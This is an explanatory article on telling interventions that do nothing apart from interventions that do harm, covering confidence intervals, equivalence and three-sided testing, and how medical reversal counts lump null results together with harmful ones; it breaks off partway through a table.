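# Interventions That Do Nothing and Interventions That Do Harm: Null Results and Sign Reversals

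## No effect, harm and reversal: what the words mean

An intervention is a deliberate attempt to change an outcome, such as a drug, a school lesson, a police tactic or a scheme for people leaving prison. Researchers evaluate interventions by comparing what happened with their best estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Many interventions fail to improve the outcome. Some leave it about where it would have been anyway, while others leave participants worse off than if they had not taken part. People say "it didn't work" in both cases, and much published research also fails to distinguish them.

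Suppose a probation service starts a mentoring programme for people leaving prison, and that without it 40 in every 100 of them would reoffend within a year. Mentoring may lower that rate to 35, leave it unchanged, or raise it to 45, perhaps because the weekly group meetings introduce people to new accomplices. Someone who sees only that 42 in 100 mentored people reoffended can't tell whether mentoring helped, did nothing or did harm. They also need to know how similar people fared without a mentor.

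### From a true effect to a study's verdict

The effect of the programme is the difference it makes. In the bad case, the effect is +5 percentage points of reoffending (in this example, a plus sign always means more reoffending). To estimate the effect, a study needs to compare the programme with something else, called a comparator, which can be nothing, a placebo, usual practice or a rival treatment. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, and a lottery gives 500 of them a mentor and the other 500 nothing. A year later, 210 of the mentored group (42%) and 200 of the others (40%) have reoffended, so the estimated effect is +2 points.

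That estimate can differ from the true effect by chance, since another lottery would have put other people in each group and produced another number. The standard error measures how much estimates typically differ from the true effect through chance alone. For two groups of this size, it is about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −4 to +8. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe such an interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

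The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero and every other assumption held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or lower, which in a simple comparison like this one means that the interval excludes zero. In the mentoring study P is about 0.52. This is a null result, which means that the observed difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero, not that the programme has no effect.

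Power is the chance, calculated before a study, that it will find a significant result if the effect is a given size. If mentoring raised reoffending from 40% to 45%, a study with 500 people in each group would detect the rise only about 36% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take roughly 1,530 people in each group. The smaller study would probably produce a null result even though the programme was causing harm.

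It therefore helps to distinguish an intervention's true effect from what a study can show about it. If the probation service decides in advance that a change of less than 2 points in either direction would not alter its plans, then 2 points is the smallest effect that matters. The true effect is either a benefit, negligible or a harm, but a study can have four possible results.

| What the study can say | An interval that would support it | What remains open |
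|---|---|---|
| Shown beneficial | −9 to −3 points | How large the benefit is |
| Shown negligible | −1 to +1 points | Only effects too small to matter |
| Shown harmful | +3 to +9 points | How large the harm is |
| Inconclusive | −4 to +8 points | Benefit, negligible effect and harm |

"Inconclusive" describes the evidence, not the programme, which helps, harms or makes little difference whether or not anybody has measured it. "Shown negligible" requires a large study, since an interval as narrow as −1 to +1 would take about 18,000 people in each group. Failing to find a benefit doesn't establish harm or a negligible effect, because each has its own formal test and needs its own evidence.

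The Justice Data Lab, a small team in the UK Ministry of Justice, compares the reoffending of people who used a service with that of similar people who did not. In its guide for readers, the team explains that a non-significant result does not mean that an intervention has no impact. If the interval runs from −5 to +3 points, the effect could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Justice Data Lab's *Reoffending behaviour after support from HMPPS CFO Activity Hubs* (2026) evaluates community centres in England that offered activities and support to people on community sentences or just out of prison. Among 2,343 men who attended, 26% reoffended within a year, against 24% of the comparison group, and the interval for the difference ran from 0 to +3 percentage points after rounding. Among 367 women, the figures were 16% and 19%, with an interval from −7 to +1. Neither difference was statistically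 significant, and the Lab warns readers not to conclude that the hubs increased reoffending, decreased it or had no effect on it. "No effect" would misdescribe both results, because nearly all of the men's interval lies on the side of harm and nearly all of the women's on the side of benefit. The Lab also could not assign people to the hubs at random, so it matched them to the comparison group using their records, and a difference in something like motivation could have produced either gap.

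By contrast, *Open University report (2nd analysis)* found that support for distance learning was associated with 13 to 19 fewer reoffences per 100 people over the year. That interval is well away from zero, so we can conclude that the support reduced reoffending.

Even careful organisations misuse these terms. The Justice Data Lab explains its 0.05 threshold as a probability of 5% or less that the result occurred by chance. Greenland and colleagues list that reading among 25 common mistakes. The calculation assumes that chance alone was at work, so it cannot also give the probability that it was. The error that matters most for telling failure from harm is reading "not significant" as "no effect". Weisburd, Lum and Yang, in *When can we conclude that treatments or programs "don't work"?*, found that evaluators in criminal justice often made this error, reporting that an intervention had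 no impact when they had shown only that they could not detect one. How results are presented affects how often readers make it too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review research with Australian university students in which 39% read non-significant results as "no effect" when they saw significance tests, but 13% did when they saw confidence intervals.

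### Three meanings of "reversal"

"Reversal" is an even looser term. People use it when an agency withdraws its advice, when a new study contradicts an old one, and when an intervention turns out to do the opposite of what its designers intended. Only the last, a sign reversal, is a claim about the direction of the true effect. The first two change a programme's reputation and can happen while its true effect stays the same.

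A change in advice does not imply that an intervention did harm. The probation service might drop mentoring because a large study has shown its effect to be negligible, or because the money ran out. Advice can also stay the same after a bad result. *Promoting learning from null or negative results in prevention science trials*, by Axford, Berry and colleagues, describes a trial of PATHS, a programme of social and emotional lessons, in one British city. The trial found no effect, but local schools went on commissioning the lessons for another three years, partly because coaches, teachers and students liked them.

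Two studies of the same effective programme can easily seem to contradict each other. Suppose that mentoring does cut reoffending, and that two teams each run a study with 80% power to detect the cut. Greenland and colleagues calculate that the chance of one study being significant and the other not is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. About one time in three, somebody could announce that the studies conflict even though the programme works. Two trials can also seem to conflict when their estimates are identical. In another example from Greenland and colleagues, both trials observe a difference of 3 units, but the standard error is 2 in one and 1 in the other, so the P values are 0.13 and 0.003 and only the second result is significant.

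A sign reversal can exist without anyone detecting it. If mentoring has raised reoffending from 40% to 45% since it began and nobody has evaluated it, the advice to use it stays in place, no findings contradict each other, and the harm continues. Even an evaluation might miss the harm. With 500 people in each group and a true effect of +5 points, the estimate would wrongly show a small benefit about one time in eighteen.

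### Worse than what?

Whether a programme counts as harmful also depends on the comparator. Suppose 40% of people reoffend with no help, 36% with mentoring and 30% with job training. A trial of mentoring against no help would find a benefit of 4 percentage points, and a trial against job training would find mentoring 6 points worse. Both results would be correct, and the second would give the service a good reason to switch to job training, but not to tell past participants that mentoring harmed them.

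The meaning of a null result also depends on what the control group receives. Axford and colleagues note that control groups in prevention trials normally receive the usual services, and they cite improvements in those services as one proposed explanation for the number of disappointing trials. A new programme that only matches a good service may itself be good. In a head-to-head trial of two similar interventions, a null result can even be good news, though if the confidence interval is wide, one could still be clearly worse than the other. Harmful usual practice gets less attention. If it raises reoffending, a new programme that raises it by the same amount will produce a null result even though both groups are harmed.

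A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds an established practice no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. Cifu and Prasad (2015), in *Medical Debates and Medical Reversal*, use stronger wording. They describe the overturned practice as inferior to an older, less intensive or less invasive one, but only sometimes inferior to no intervention. An operation that works less well than a course of exercises may still be better than no treatment, so the number of medical reversals does not show how many treatments were worse than nothing.

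### Side effects, net harm and McCord's complaint

The mentoring example has so far had only one outcome, but real programmes have many, and some can improve while others get worse. Suppose mentoring cuts reoffending from 40% to 35% but also causes depression in 2 of every 100 participants. The depression is a harmful side effect. The programme does net harm only if its harms outweigh its benefits across all the outcomes that matter, and a statistical test cannot determine how much weight each outcome should get. Researchers who measured only reoffending would call the programme beneficial, which is correct for that outcome but leaves out the depression.

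The Activity Hubs analysis has a small example of one outcome looking worse while another looks better. Men who attended on at least three days and later reoffended did so sooner than their counterparts in the comparison group, after 183 days on average against 197. But their first new offence was more often of the least serious legal class (33% against 24%). Both differences were significant, but they are weak evidence. They concern only the 147 men who reoffended, and the original matching doesn't ensure that these men were similar to the reoffenders in the comparison group. The Justice Data Lab also made 28 such comparisons, of which one or two would likely be significant by chance. Still, anyone judging the hubs on these figures would need to decide whether reoffending sooner is worse than committing a more serious offence.

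The criminologist Joan McCord thought that evaluators were asking too narrow a question. They asked only whether a programme worked, and the answer is "no" both for a programme that did nothing and for one that made its participants more likely to offend. *Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) describes five types of crime prevention programme that had harmful effects even though their rationale, design and execution all looked promising. McCord argued that evaluators should test for harm as deliberately as for benefit, using a comparison group and a broad range of outcomes. Without a comparison group, they cannot tell whether participants would have done better outside the programme. They may also miss harm if they measure too few outcomes, since by her account some programmes reduce crime but increase mental illness and alcohol abuse.

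McCord was especially critical of evaluations that rely on clients' expressions of appreciation. A man can be sincerely grateful to his mentor and still be back in court sooner than he would have been without one. McCord chose her examples because harm had occurred, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs. They do show that well-intentioned, competently delivered programs can cause harm.

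## How one study can show harm, show no meaningful effect, or show neither

McCord wanted evaluators to test for harm as deliberately as for benefit. To do so, they need a method that can show that an intervention is harmful, that it is beneficial, or that its effect is too small to matter. The usual significance test can never show that an intervention has no effect. Three-sided testing can show any of these three results, but it requires researchers to decide how large an effect must be to matter. Most objections to the procedure concern that decision.

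### Why a significance test cannot establish "no effect"

A significance test can only reject its null hypothesis, usually that the true effect is exactly zero, or fail to reject it. With 500 people in each group, the mentoring study could reject neither an effect of zero nor a rise of 5 percentage points in reoffending. Failing to reject an effect does not prove it, so the study does not show that mentoring does nothing, any more than it shows that mentoring raises reoffending by 5 points.

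A larger study narrows the interval, but the interval always contains some values other than zero. Bayesian methods only partly solve this problem. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, so it can favour an effect of exactly zero over a specified spread of other effects. But Patra and Jha (2026) caution in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that such a result does not by itself show that any effect that exists is too small to matter.

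The ordinary significance test also makes it easier to claim "no effect" from a noisy study. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, points out that researchers who want to make this claim start by assuming it is true and reject it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. A noisier study is less likely to provide that evidence.

Researchers sometimes defend a null result by saying their study had enough power to find an effect if there was one. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, call this argument logically flawed, and the mentoring example shows why. With about 1,530 people in each group, the study has 80% power to detect a rise in reoffending from 40% to 45%. Suppose it then finds rates of 40% and 43%. The result is null, with P about 0.09, but the confidence interval runs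 from −0.5 to +6.5 points, so the study can't rule out the 5-point rise it was designed to detect.

Conversely, a significant result does not show that an effect is large enough to matter. Patra and Jha work through two invented trials of a reading app, measuring scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread). The app's users score 0.30 higher in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and 0.03 higher in a trial with 10,000 per group. The p-value is 0.034 in both. The school district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 would not justify the cost, so the larger trial shows a real gain that is too small to justify buying the app. The smaller trial is compatible with gains from 0.02 to 0.58, so it does not show whether the app is worth buying.

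### Ruling out effects that matter

Equivalence testing reverses the usual hypotheses. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that matters, then test the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction.

Suppose an education authority tries out a programme meant to raise maths scores, and decides that a change of less than 0.10 standard deviations would not alter its plans. A gain of 0.10 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A negative effect means lower scores, and so harm. The standard way to show that an effect is negligible is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a harm of 0.10 or more and the other to reject a benefit of 0.10 or more. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above −0.10 and at least 1.645 standard errors below +0.10.

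A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the procedure amounts to checking whether the whole interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10. With this procedure, noise makes it harder to claim "no effect", because it widens the interval. Researchers who only want to rule out harm can use the first test alone. This is called a non-inferiority test, and drug companies often use it to compare a new drug with an existing one.

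A programme can fail an equivalence test because the data establish a large harm or because they are too noisy to establish anything, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

### Three hypotheses and four verdicts

*Three‐sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) closed the gap for clinical trials, and *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) explains the method for researchers in other fields. The method divides the possible true effects into three non-overlapping ranges. In the maths example, these are harm (below −0.10), a negligible effect (from −0.10 to +0.10) and benefit (above +0.10). Researchers test the three corresponding hypotheses at once and reach one of four verdicts.

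| Verdict | When researchers reach it |
|---|---|
| Shown harmful | The whole 95% interval lies below −0.10 |
| Shown negligible | The whole 90% interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10 |
| Shown beneficial | The whole 95% interval lies above +0.10 |
| Inconclusive | None of these is the case |

The two intervals differ because the number of possible mistakes differs. If the true effect is negligible, researchers could wrongly declare harm or benefit. To keep the total risk at 5% or less, they allow 2.5% for each mistake, so they use a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail.

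Wrongly declaring an effect negligible is another matter. The true effect would have to be either a harm that matters or a benefit that matters, and it cannot be both. If it is a harm, researchers go wrong only when the test against harm fails them, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for a benefit. Each test can therefore run at the full 5%, which corresponds to a 90% interval. (Isager and Fitzgerald's working paper swaps the formulas for the two intervals in one passage, but Isager and Fitzgerald's slides have them the right way round.)

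The difference matters only near the threshold, as an example in the tutorial shows. A company tries a sales tactic in some of its branches and decides a change of less than $10,000 in monthly sales is negligible. It will ban the tactic if it is harmful, require it if it is beneficial, and let branches choose if the effect is negligible. The standard error is $3,000. If the branches using the tactic sell $4,500 more than the others, the 90% interval runs from about −$400 to +$9,400, and the company can call the effect negligible even though the 95% interval extends past $10,000. If they sell $15,500 less, the 90% interval lies entirely below −$10,000, but the 95% interval extends up to about −$9,600, so the company does not have enough evidence for a ban.

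Repeated checking undermines the 5% guarantee. This is a problem for Isager and Fitzgerald's suggestion that the company keep collecting data after an inconclusive result until it reaches a verdict. Patra and Jha simulated studies of an intervention with no effect, checking an ordinary P value up to 100 times and stopping as soon as it fell below 0.05. They found a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. A company that wants to keep checking needs a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025).

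### Four trials

Suppose the education authority now runs four trials, each comparing a programme with usual lessons. A standard error of 0.04 requires about 1,250 pupils in each group, and one of 0.10 requires about 200.

| Programme | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths app | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.28 to −0.12 | −0.27 to −0.13 | Shown harmful |
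| Chess club | +0.01 | 0.04 | −0.07 to +0.09 | −0.06 to +0.08 | Shown negligible |
| Summer school | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.28 to +0.12 | −0.24 to +0.08 | Inconclusive |
| Homework club | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.18 to −0.02 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Inconclusive, but below zero |

The maths app is the simplest case. Even the most favourable value in its 95% interval, −0.12, is a harm that matters.

The chess club and the summer school both produced null results, with P values of 0.80 and 0.42. Saying that the chess club had no effect is close to the truth, since the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Saying the same of the summer school could be badly wrong, because its interval includes harms larger than the app's estimated harm.

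The summer school trial was too small to show a negligible effect, whatever it found. With a standard error of 0.10, the 90% interval is 0.33 wide, so it can't fit inside the range of negligible effects, which is only 0.20 wide. But the interval stops at +0.08, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out a benefit large enough to matter. Three-sided testing has more power than the usual two-sided approach to reach partial conclusions of this kind, which Goeman and colleagues count as an advantage. If the authority is deciding whether to adopt the summer school to raise maths scores, this result is enough to decide against it, but the authority still doesn't know whether the pupils who attended were worse off for it.

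People are most likely to misreport the homework club result. P is 0.012, so a headline could fairly say that the club significantly lowered scores. But the study doesn't establish how much it lowered them, because the estimate is exactly at the threshold and the data fit a harm of 0.05 as well as one of 0.15. Isager and Fitzgerald note that researchers can add an ordinary test against zero to the three-sided test without further correction, which lets them report their findings about direction and size separately.

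Establishing the size of a harm usually takes far more data than establishing that it exists. If the club's true effect were −0.15, a trial would need about 700 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect was below zero, and about 6,300 in each group to have the same chance of showing that it was below −0.10. The second number is nine times as large because −0.15 is a third as far from −0.10 as it is from zero.

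Patra and Jha describe one way to summarise these results in a single number, the second-generation p-value, which is essentially the share of the 95% interval that lies in the negligible range. It is 0 for the maths app and 1 for the chess club, as it should be. But it is 0.51 for the summer school and 0.50 for the homework club, although only the homework club's data show that scores fell. Reporting the interval keeps this difference visible.

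### How often "no effect" survives an equivalence test

Fitzgerald tested how well the evidence supported published claims of "no effect". Fitzgerald searched abstracts in five leading economics journals from 2020 to 2023 and found 279 such claims in 158 articles. Using public data, Fitzgerald could reproduce 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims, from 81 articles. More than 90% of these estimates were not significantly different from zero.

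The studies measured outcomes such as wages and votes in different units, so Fitzgerald converted each estimate to two common scales. The first was standard deviations, with effects between −0.2 and +0.2 counted as negligible. The second was the partial correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two variables move together after controlling for others. On this scale, effects between −0.1 and +0.1 counted as negligible. Both thresholds are conventional benchmarks for a "small" effect, but Fitzgerald calls them lenient because more than a quarter of published estimates in economics are smaller than a partial correlation of 0.1. For each claim, Fitzgerald calculated the share of estimates that failed the equivalence test, then averaged the shares across claims so that a claim with 55 estimates would not outweigh a claim with one.

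On average, 36–39% of a claim's estimates failed on the standard deviation scale, and 61–63% failed on the partial correlation scale. The small differences within each range come from different ways of weighting claims and articles. The choice of scale therefore accounts for nearly all of the headline range of 36–63%.

The higher figure is less alarming than it looks, because at least half of the estimates could not have passed on this scale whatever their value. The standard error of a partial correlation depends mainly on the study's degrees of freedom, which are roughly the independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise. The median estimate had about 180, and at that level even an estimate of exactly zero has a 90% interval from about −0.12 to +0.12, and so fails. Studies with thousands of participants can have few degrees of freedom if the participants come in groups,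 such as villages or schools, because the number of groups then sets the limit. The 36–39% figure is a safer guide to how often the evidence for "no effect" leaves a sizeable effect possible.

Imprecision was the main cause of failure on both scales. The median estimate was only 0.036 standard deviations, but about a third of the estimates came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

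Fitzgerald concludes that many of the null claims are probably false negatives, meaning that economists have dismissed real effects that matter. The failure rate alone does not establish this, because it measures how much of the evidence falls short of proving the claims, and some unproven claims will be true. The test was also stricter than necessary for some claims. Of the original 279, 62 concerned only one direction of effect, for instance that a policy had no positive effect. Such a claim is compatible with harm, but its estimates would fail the test if they did not rule out a large harm.

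The study does establish that readers cannot take "no effect" in a leading journal to mean that anyone has ruled out harm. Readers get little warning from the wording, since 73% of the 279 claims had no qualification about significance, size or strength of evidence. Economists seem to know this already. When Fitzgerald surveyed 62 researchers, their median acceptable failure rate was about 11–13%, and their median prediction of the actual rate was 35–38%.

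### Who chooses the threshold, and when

All these verdicts depend on the chosen threshold, so a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can choose the verdict. With the same data, the maths app counts as harmful at any threshold up to 0.12, the result is inconclusive between 0.12 and 0.27, and the effect counts as negligible above 0.27.

Campbell and Gustafson examine the extreme case, in which researchers always set the threshold just beyond the far end of their 90% interval and so always find a negligible effect. In their simulations, the more closely the threshold followed the data, the more often researchers wrongly declared large effects negligible. When the threshold was independent of the data, the error rate stayed at the intended 5%. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a valid threshold must be independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance is one way to ensure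 this, but not the only one.

Two of their examples from drug regulation support this. The makers of the inhaled insulin Afrezza tried to show that it was better than an existing treatment and failed. They had not set a non-inferiority threshold in advance, but the US Food and Drug Administration still accepted that Afrezza was not meaningfully worse, because its reviewer could apply the standard threshold for insulins, which was independent of this trial. The researchers testing ximelagatran, a pill for preventing strokes, did set a threshold in advance, a difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots, and the drug met it in two trials. The agency's advisers then judged the threshold too generous. The agency refused approval partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

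The ximelagatran case shows that announcing a threshold early doesn't make it a good one. Fitzgerald makes the same point about economists, who could register a very wide threshold before they start. Fitzgerald proposes asking independent experts, or people with a stake in the outcome, for the smallest effect they would care about, and using the median answer. Campbell and Gustafson would also let someone other than the researchers choose the threshold, such as a regulator, a journal editor or another party with nothing to gain.

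Fitzgerald's re-analysis used general benchmarks, which Isager and Fitzgerald advise against for individual studies. Fitzgerald defends them as a way to judge a whole literature at once, and also tested how much they affected the results. Lowering the failure rate on the partial correlation scale to 13% would require treating a correlation of 0.32 as negligible, even though 0.32 is larger than nearly 75% of published estimates in economics. No reasonable threshold supports the null claims on that scale, although this is partly due to the shortage of degrees of freedom.

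Koobs and Koning, two statisticians at Erasmus University Rotterdam, question whether researchers should test a single threshold. One alternative is to report the smallest threshold at which a result would count as negligible. This is about 0.08 for the chess club, 0.17 for the homework club, 0.25 for the summer school and 0.27 for the maths app. A reader who thinks a change of 0.15 is trivial can then see that only the chess club's effect counts as negligible. These figures describe the data well, but a researcher cannot validly adopt one as the threshold and then conclude that the effect is negligible, as in Campbell and Gustafson's extreme case.

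Using an ordinary significance test doesn't avoid the choice of threshold, because the test in effect sets it at zero. In a large enough study, a harm too small for any participant to notice will therefore be "significant". Readers can criticise a threshold more easily when researchers state and defend it.

### Should harm and benefit have the same threshold?

Goeman and colleagues designed their method to treat the two sides of a comparison alike. This makes sense for two drugs of similar price, where a doctor would switch in either direction for the same gain, but less sense when the alternative is doing nothing. In Patra and Jha's example, the district ignores gains below 0.2 because licences cost money and the app takes teachers' time. Those are no reasons to ignore a loss of 0.1, since the district would have spent the money and time and ended up with slightly weaker readers. Fitzgerald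 argues similarly that when an organisation picks one costly intervention from among several, even a small negative effect matters, because the organisation gave up the alternatives. In such cases, the threshold for harm should be closer to zero than the threshold for benefit.

A threshold should mark the point at which a decision changes, so different decisions can have different thresholds. When the district is deciding whether to buy an app, only the threshold for benefit matters, because the district should refuse a useless app as well as a harmful one. The threshold for harm matters when harm would call for more than a refusal, such as withdrawing an app that pupils enjoy, offering extra lessons to those who used it, or warning other districts.

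Lowering the threshold for harm makes harm easier to establish and harder to rule out. Suppose the education authority lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the threshold for benefit to 0.20. If the homework club's true effect is −0.15, a trial now needs about 1,600 pupils in each group, instead of 6,300, for an 80% chance of showing harm. But the chess club's results no longer show that its effect is negligible, because the 90% interval reaches −0.06. If a programme has no effect, a trial would need about 4,900 pupils in each group, up from 1,700, for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible. Unequal thresholds also give interested parties a second number to manipulate, since a critic can set the threshold for harm near zero and a promoter can set it far from zero. The same people should therefore set both thresholds at the same time, before seeing the results.

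## How reversal counts and evidence ratings combine failure with harm

Researchers planning a single study can set thresholds in advance and test for harm, benefit and a negligible effect. Reviewers estimating how often a whole field is wrong have to rely on trials that others have published, which they usually sort by whether the result was statistically significant. The best-known of these reviews count medical reversals. Their counts are good evidence that doctors often adopt practices before anyone has shown that they work. But the reviewers coded harmful and null results in the same way, so the counts are poor evidence of how often such practices hurt patients.

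### From 3,017 trials to 396 reversals

The largest count comes from *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). It covered the original research articles in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 articles, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice, such as a drug, an operation, a screening test or a way of organising care.

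They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning those that patients could get only by joining a trial, because a new drug that fails its first test does not overturn an existing practice. That left 1,644 trials of established practices, which guidelines recommended or doctors were shown to use outside trials, even occasionally. The team then dropped 1,229 trials with positive or inconclusive results, leaving 415 tentative reversals. Finally, they looked for a systematic review of each practice (a study that gathers and weighs all the trials on a question) and removed 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial, leaving 396 reversals.

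Reversal counts combine failure with harm mainly because of how trial results were coded. A trial was coded as positive if it met its primary endpoint, the main outcome by which its researchers had planned to judge the practice. It was coded as negative if it missed that endpoint, or if it measured an outcome such as survival or quality of life and did not show that the practice was statistically superior to the older or lesser treatment in the control group.

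All four of the education authority's imaginary trials would be negative under this rule, because no programme beat usual lessons. If the programmes had been established medical practices, they would have added four to the count of reversals. The total would not show that the maths app and the homework club lowered scores, the chess club made a negligible difference, and the summer school trial was too small to be conclusive.

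In their published reply to peer reviewers, Herrera-Perez and colleagues explain that some interventions caused statistically significant harm, and that they coded those trials as negative because the interventions had not met their primary endpoints.

The same group included imprecise results, so a trial that ran to its planned end with a very wide confidence interval was coded as negative. The team used its "inconclusive" code mainly when a trial's outcomes conflicted, as when a stroke treatment prolonged survival without improving patients' ability to function. They also used it when a trial stopped early for a reason other than futility or adverse events.

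Even an effective treatment can be counted as a reversal. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one counted as a reversal unless it showed a benefit over the cheaper one. If two painkillers relieve pain equally well and one costs twice as much, the expensive one is a reversal. This makes sense for a team looking for low-value care, but it makes the count even less like a list of treatments that do nothing.

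Non-inferiority trials counted as positive if they met the margin set in advance, so two trials with identical data could get opposite codes. Suppose researchers estimate that an established treatment cures between 2 percentage points fewer and 2 points more patients than its predecessor. The trial is coded negative if they set out to show that the treatment was better, but positive if they set out to show that it was no more than 3 points worse.

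### Did the practices fail, or did the trials?

A rule that relies on statistical significance counts many trials as negative even though they suggested a benefit, because P was not below 0.05. Suppose that 100 established practices all work, and that researchers test each one in a trial with 80% power. About 20 trials will miss significance, and each will be counted as a tentative reversal. In the 2019 data, 415 of the 1,644 trials of established practices (25%) were negative. Nobody knows how much power those trials had to detect the true effects, so it would be wrong to subtract a fifth and call the rest genuine reversals. Still, significance testing could produce a figure not far below 25% even if every practice worked.

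The systematic reviews are the best answer to this objection. They confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and contradicted only another 19, which the team had removed from the list, so reviews that reached a conclusion agreed with the trial about 92% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because a review could confirm a reversal only if it included the trial in question, so the two rest partly on the same evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the reviews, although 147 of the 209 confirmations came from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful methods. The review was inconclusive for another 109 reversals, and 78 had no review, so 187 entries, or 47% of the list, have no confirming review.

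The team also had two people code every trial independently, a third settle disagreements, and four physicians check each reversal. It published the whole list so that others could reclassify the entries. These steps protect against careless coding, but they can't correct for a rule that treats "not significant" as failure.

The rule can reasonably be defended as a guide to practice. If a large trial doesn't show that an expensive operation works better than a course of exercises, surgeons have a good reason to stop offering the operation routinely, and its advocates should have to show that it is better.

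### Three counts and their denominators

The 2019 count extended the one in *A decade of reversal* (2013), which covered the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010 and used much the same definition of a reversal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, it classed 146 as reversals and 138 as reaffirmations. The other 79 were inconclusive.

A later count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (2021), covered three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Haslam, Gill and colleagues coded a trial as negative if its primary endpoint did not reach statistical significance. If a trial had both overall survival and progression-free survival as primary endpoints, they used overall survival. They found 68 potential reversals and removed four that reviews contradicted. Of the remaining 64, only 20 had a confirming review, and 41 had no review.

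| Count | Trials or articles on a medical practice | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share of all | Share of tests of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine, 2001–2010 | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The 40% is a share of tests of established practice, while the 13% and the 4% are shares of all trials, including trials of new treatments, which could not have been reversals. People nonetheless quote the three figures as if they measured the same thing. As shares of tests of established practice, they are 40%, 24% and 13%. The remaining gap could come from the choice of journals, the years covered or differences in coding.

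None of these figures measures the share of medical practice that doesn't work, because researchers choose which practices to test and probably test the doubtful ones more often. Prasad and Cifu (2013) nevertheless infer in *The reversal of cardiology practices* that nearly half of medical practices may be in error. They also report 146 out of 363 as 46%, when it is 40%.

Prasad and Cifu argue that if doctors adopted practices only after one unbiased trial with P below 0.05, reversals would happen 5% of the time. That doesn't follow, because 5% is about the chance that a useless practice produces a significant result in one trial. The share of adopted practices that later fail also depends on how many useless practices researchers test and how often later trials miss a real benefit.

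### "No survival benefits"

The cardiology article also shows how a summary can omit harm. In the abstract, Prasad and Cifu say that two famous trials, COURAGE and CAST, showed that the treatments "offered no survival benefits".

In the COURAGE trial, more than 2,000 people with stable coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries, but no emergency) received the best available drug treatment. Half also routinely received stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. After 4.6 years, the two groups did not differ in their combined rate of death, heart attack and stroke. Patients with stents needed fewer later procedures to restore blood flow, roughly one fewer for every 12 stents, and reported less chest pain for up to two years. But the control group had no sham operation, so the pain relief may have been a placebo response, as Prasad and Cifu point out.

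CAST was a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, and Prasad and Cifu report in the body of the article that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. "No survival benefits" is true of both treatments, but it is also true of any treatment that does not save lives, including one that kills people. Someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the CAST drugs increased deaths.

Null results that lean towards harm fall between those two cases. The AFFIRM trial compared two ways of managing atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, in over 4,000 patients. More patients died in the group whose doctors tried to restore a normal rhythm than in the group whose doctors only controlled the heart rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prasad and Cifu report both the verdict that restoring the rhythm was not superior and the extra deaths, which a reader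 could not infer from the verdict alone.

News reports distinguish even less between failure and harm. The Medical Xpress headline *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013) would be accurate whether all 146 had zero net benefit or all 146 did more harm than good.

### Twenty reversals sorted by direction

Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe 20 of their reversals individually, mostly with effect sizes, so these can be sorted by what the trials reported. They picked the 20 to cover a range of specialties and types of practice, so the proportions below are only illustrative and can't be generalized to the other 376.

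| What the trial reported | Practices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse on a major outcome | Steroid implants for eye inflammation; wearable devices for weight loss; chest-compression machines; off-pump heart bypass (first trial) | 4 |
| No significant difference on the main outcome, but more complications | Immediate delivery when waters break early; compression stockings after a stroke; catheters to monitor heart failure | 3 |
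| Worse than a rival treatment, mostly no better than placebo | Zopiclone, a sleeping pill | 1 |
| A mixture of benefits and harms | Hormone therapy after the menopause | 1 |
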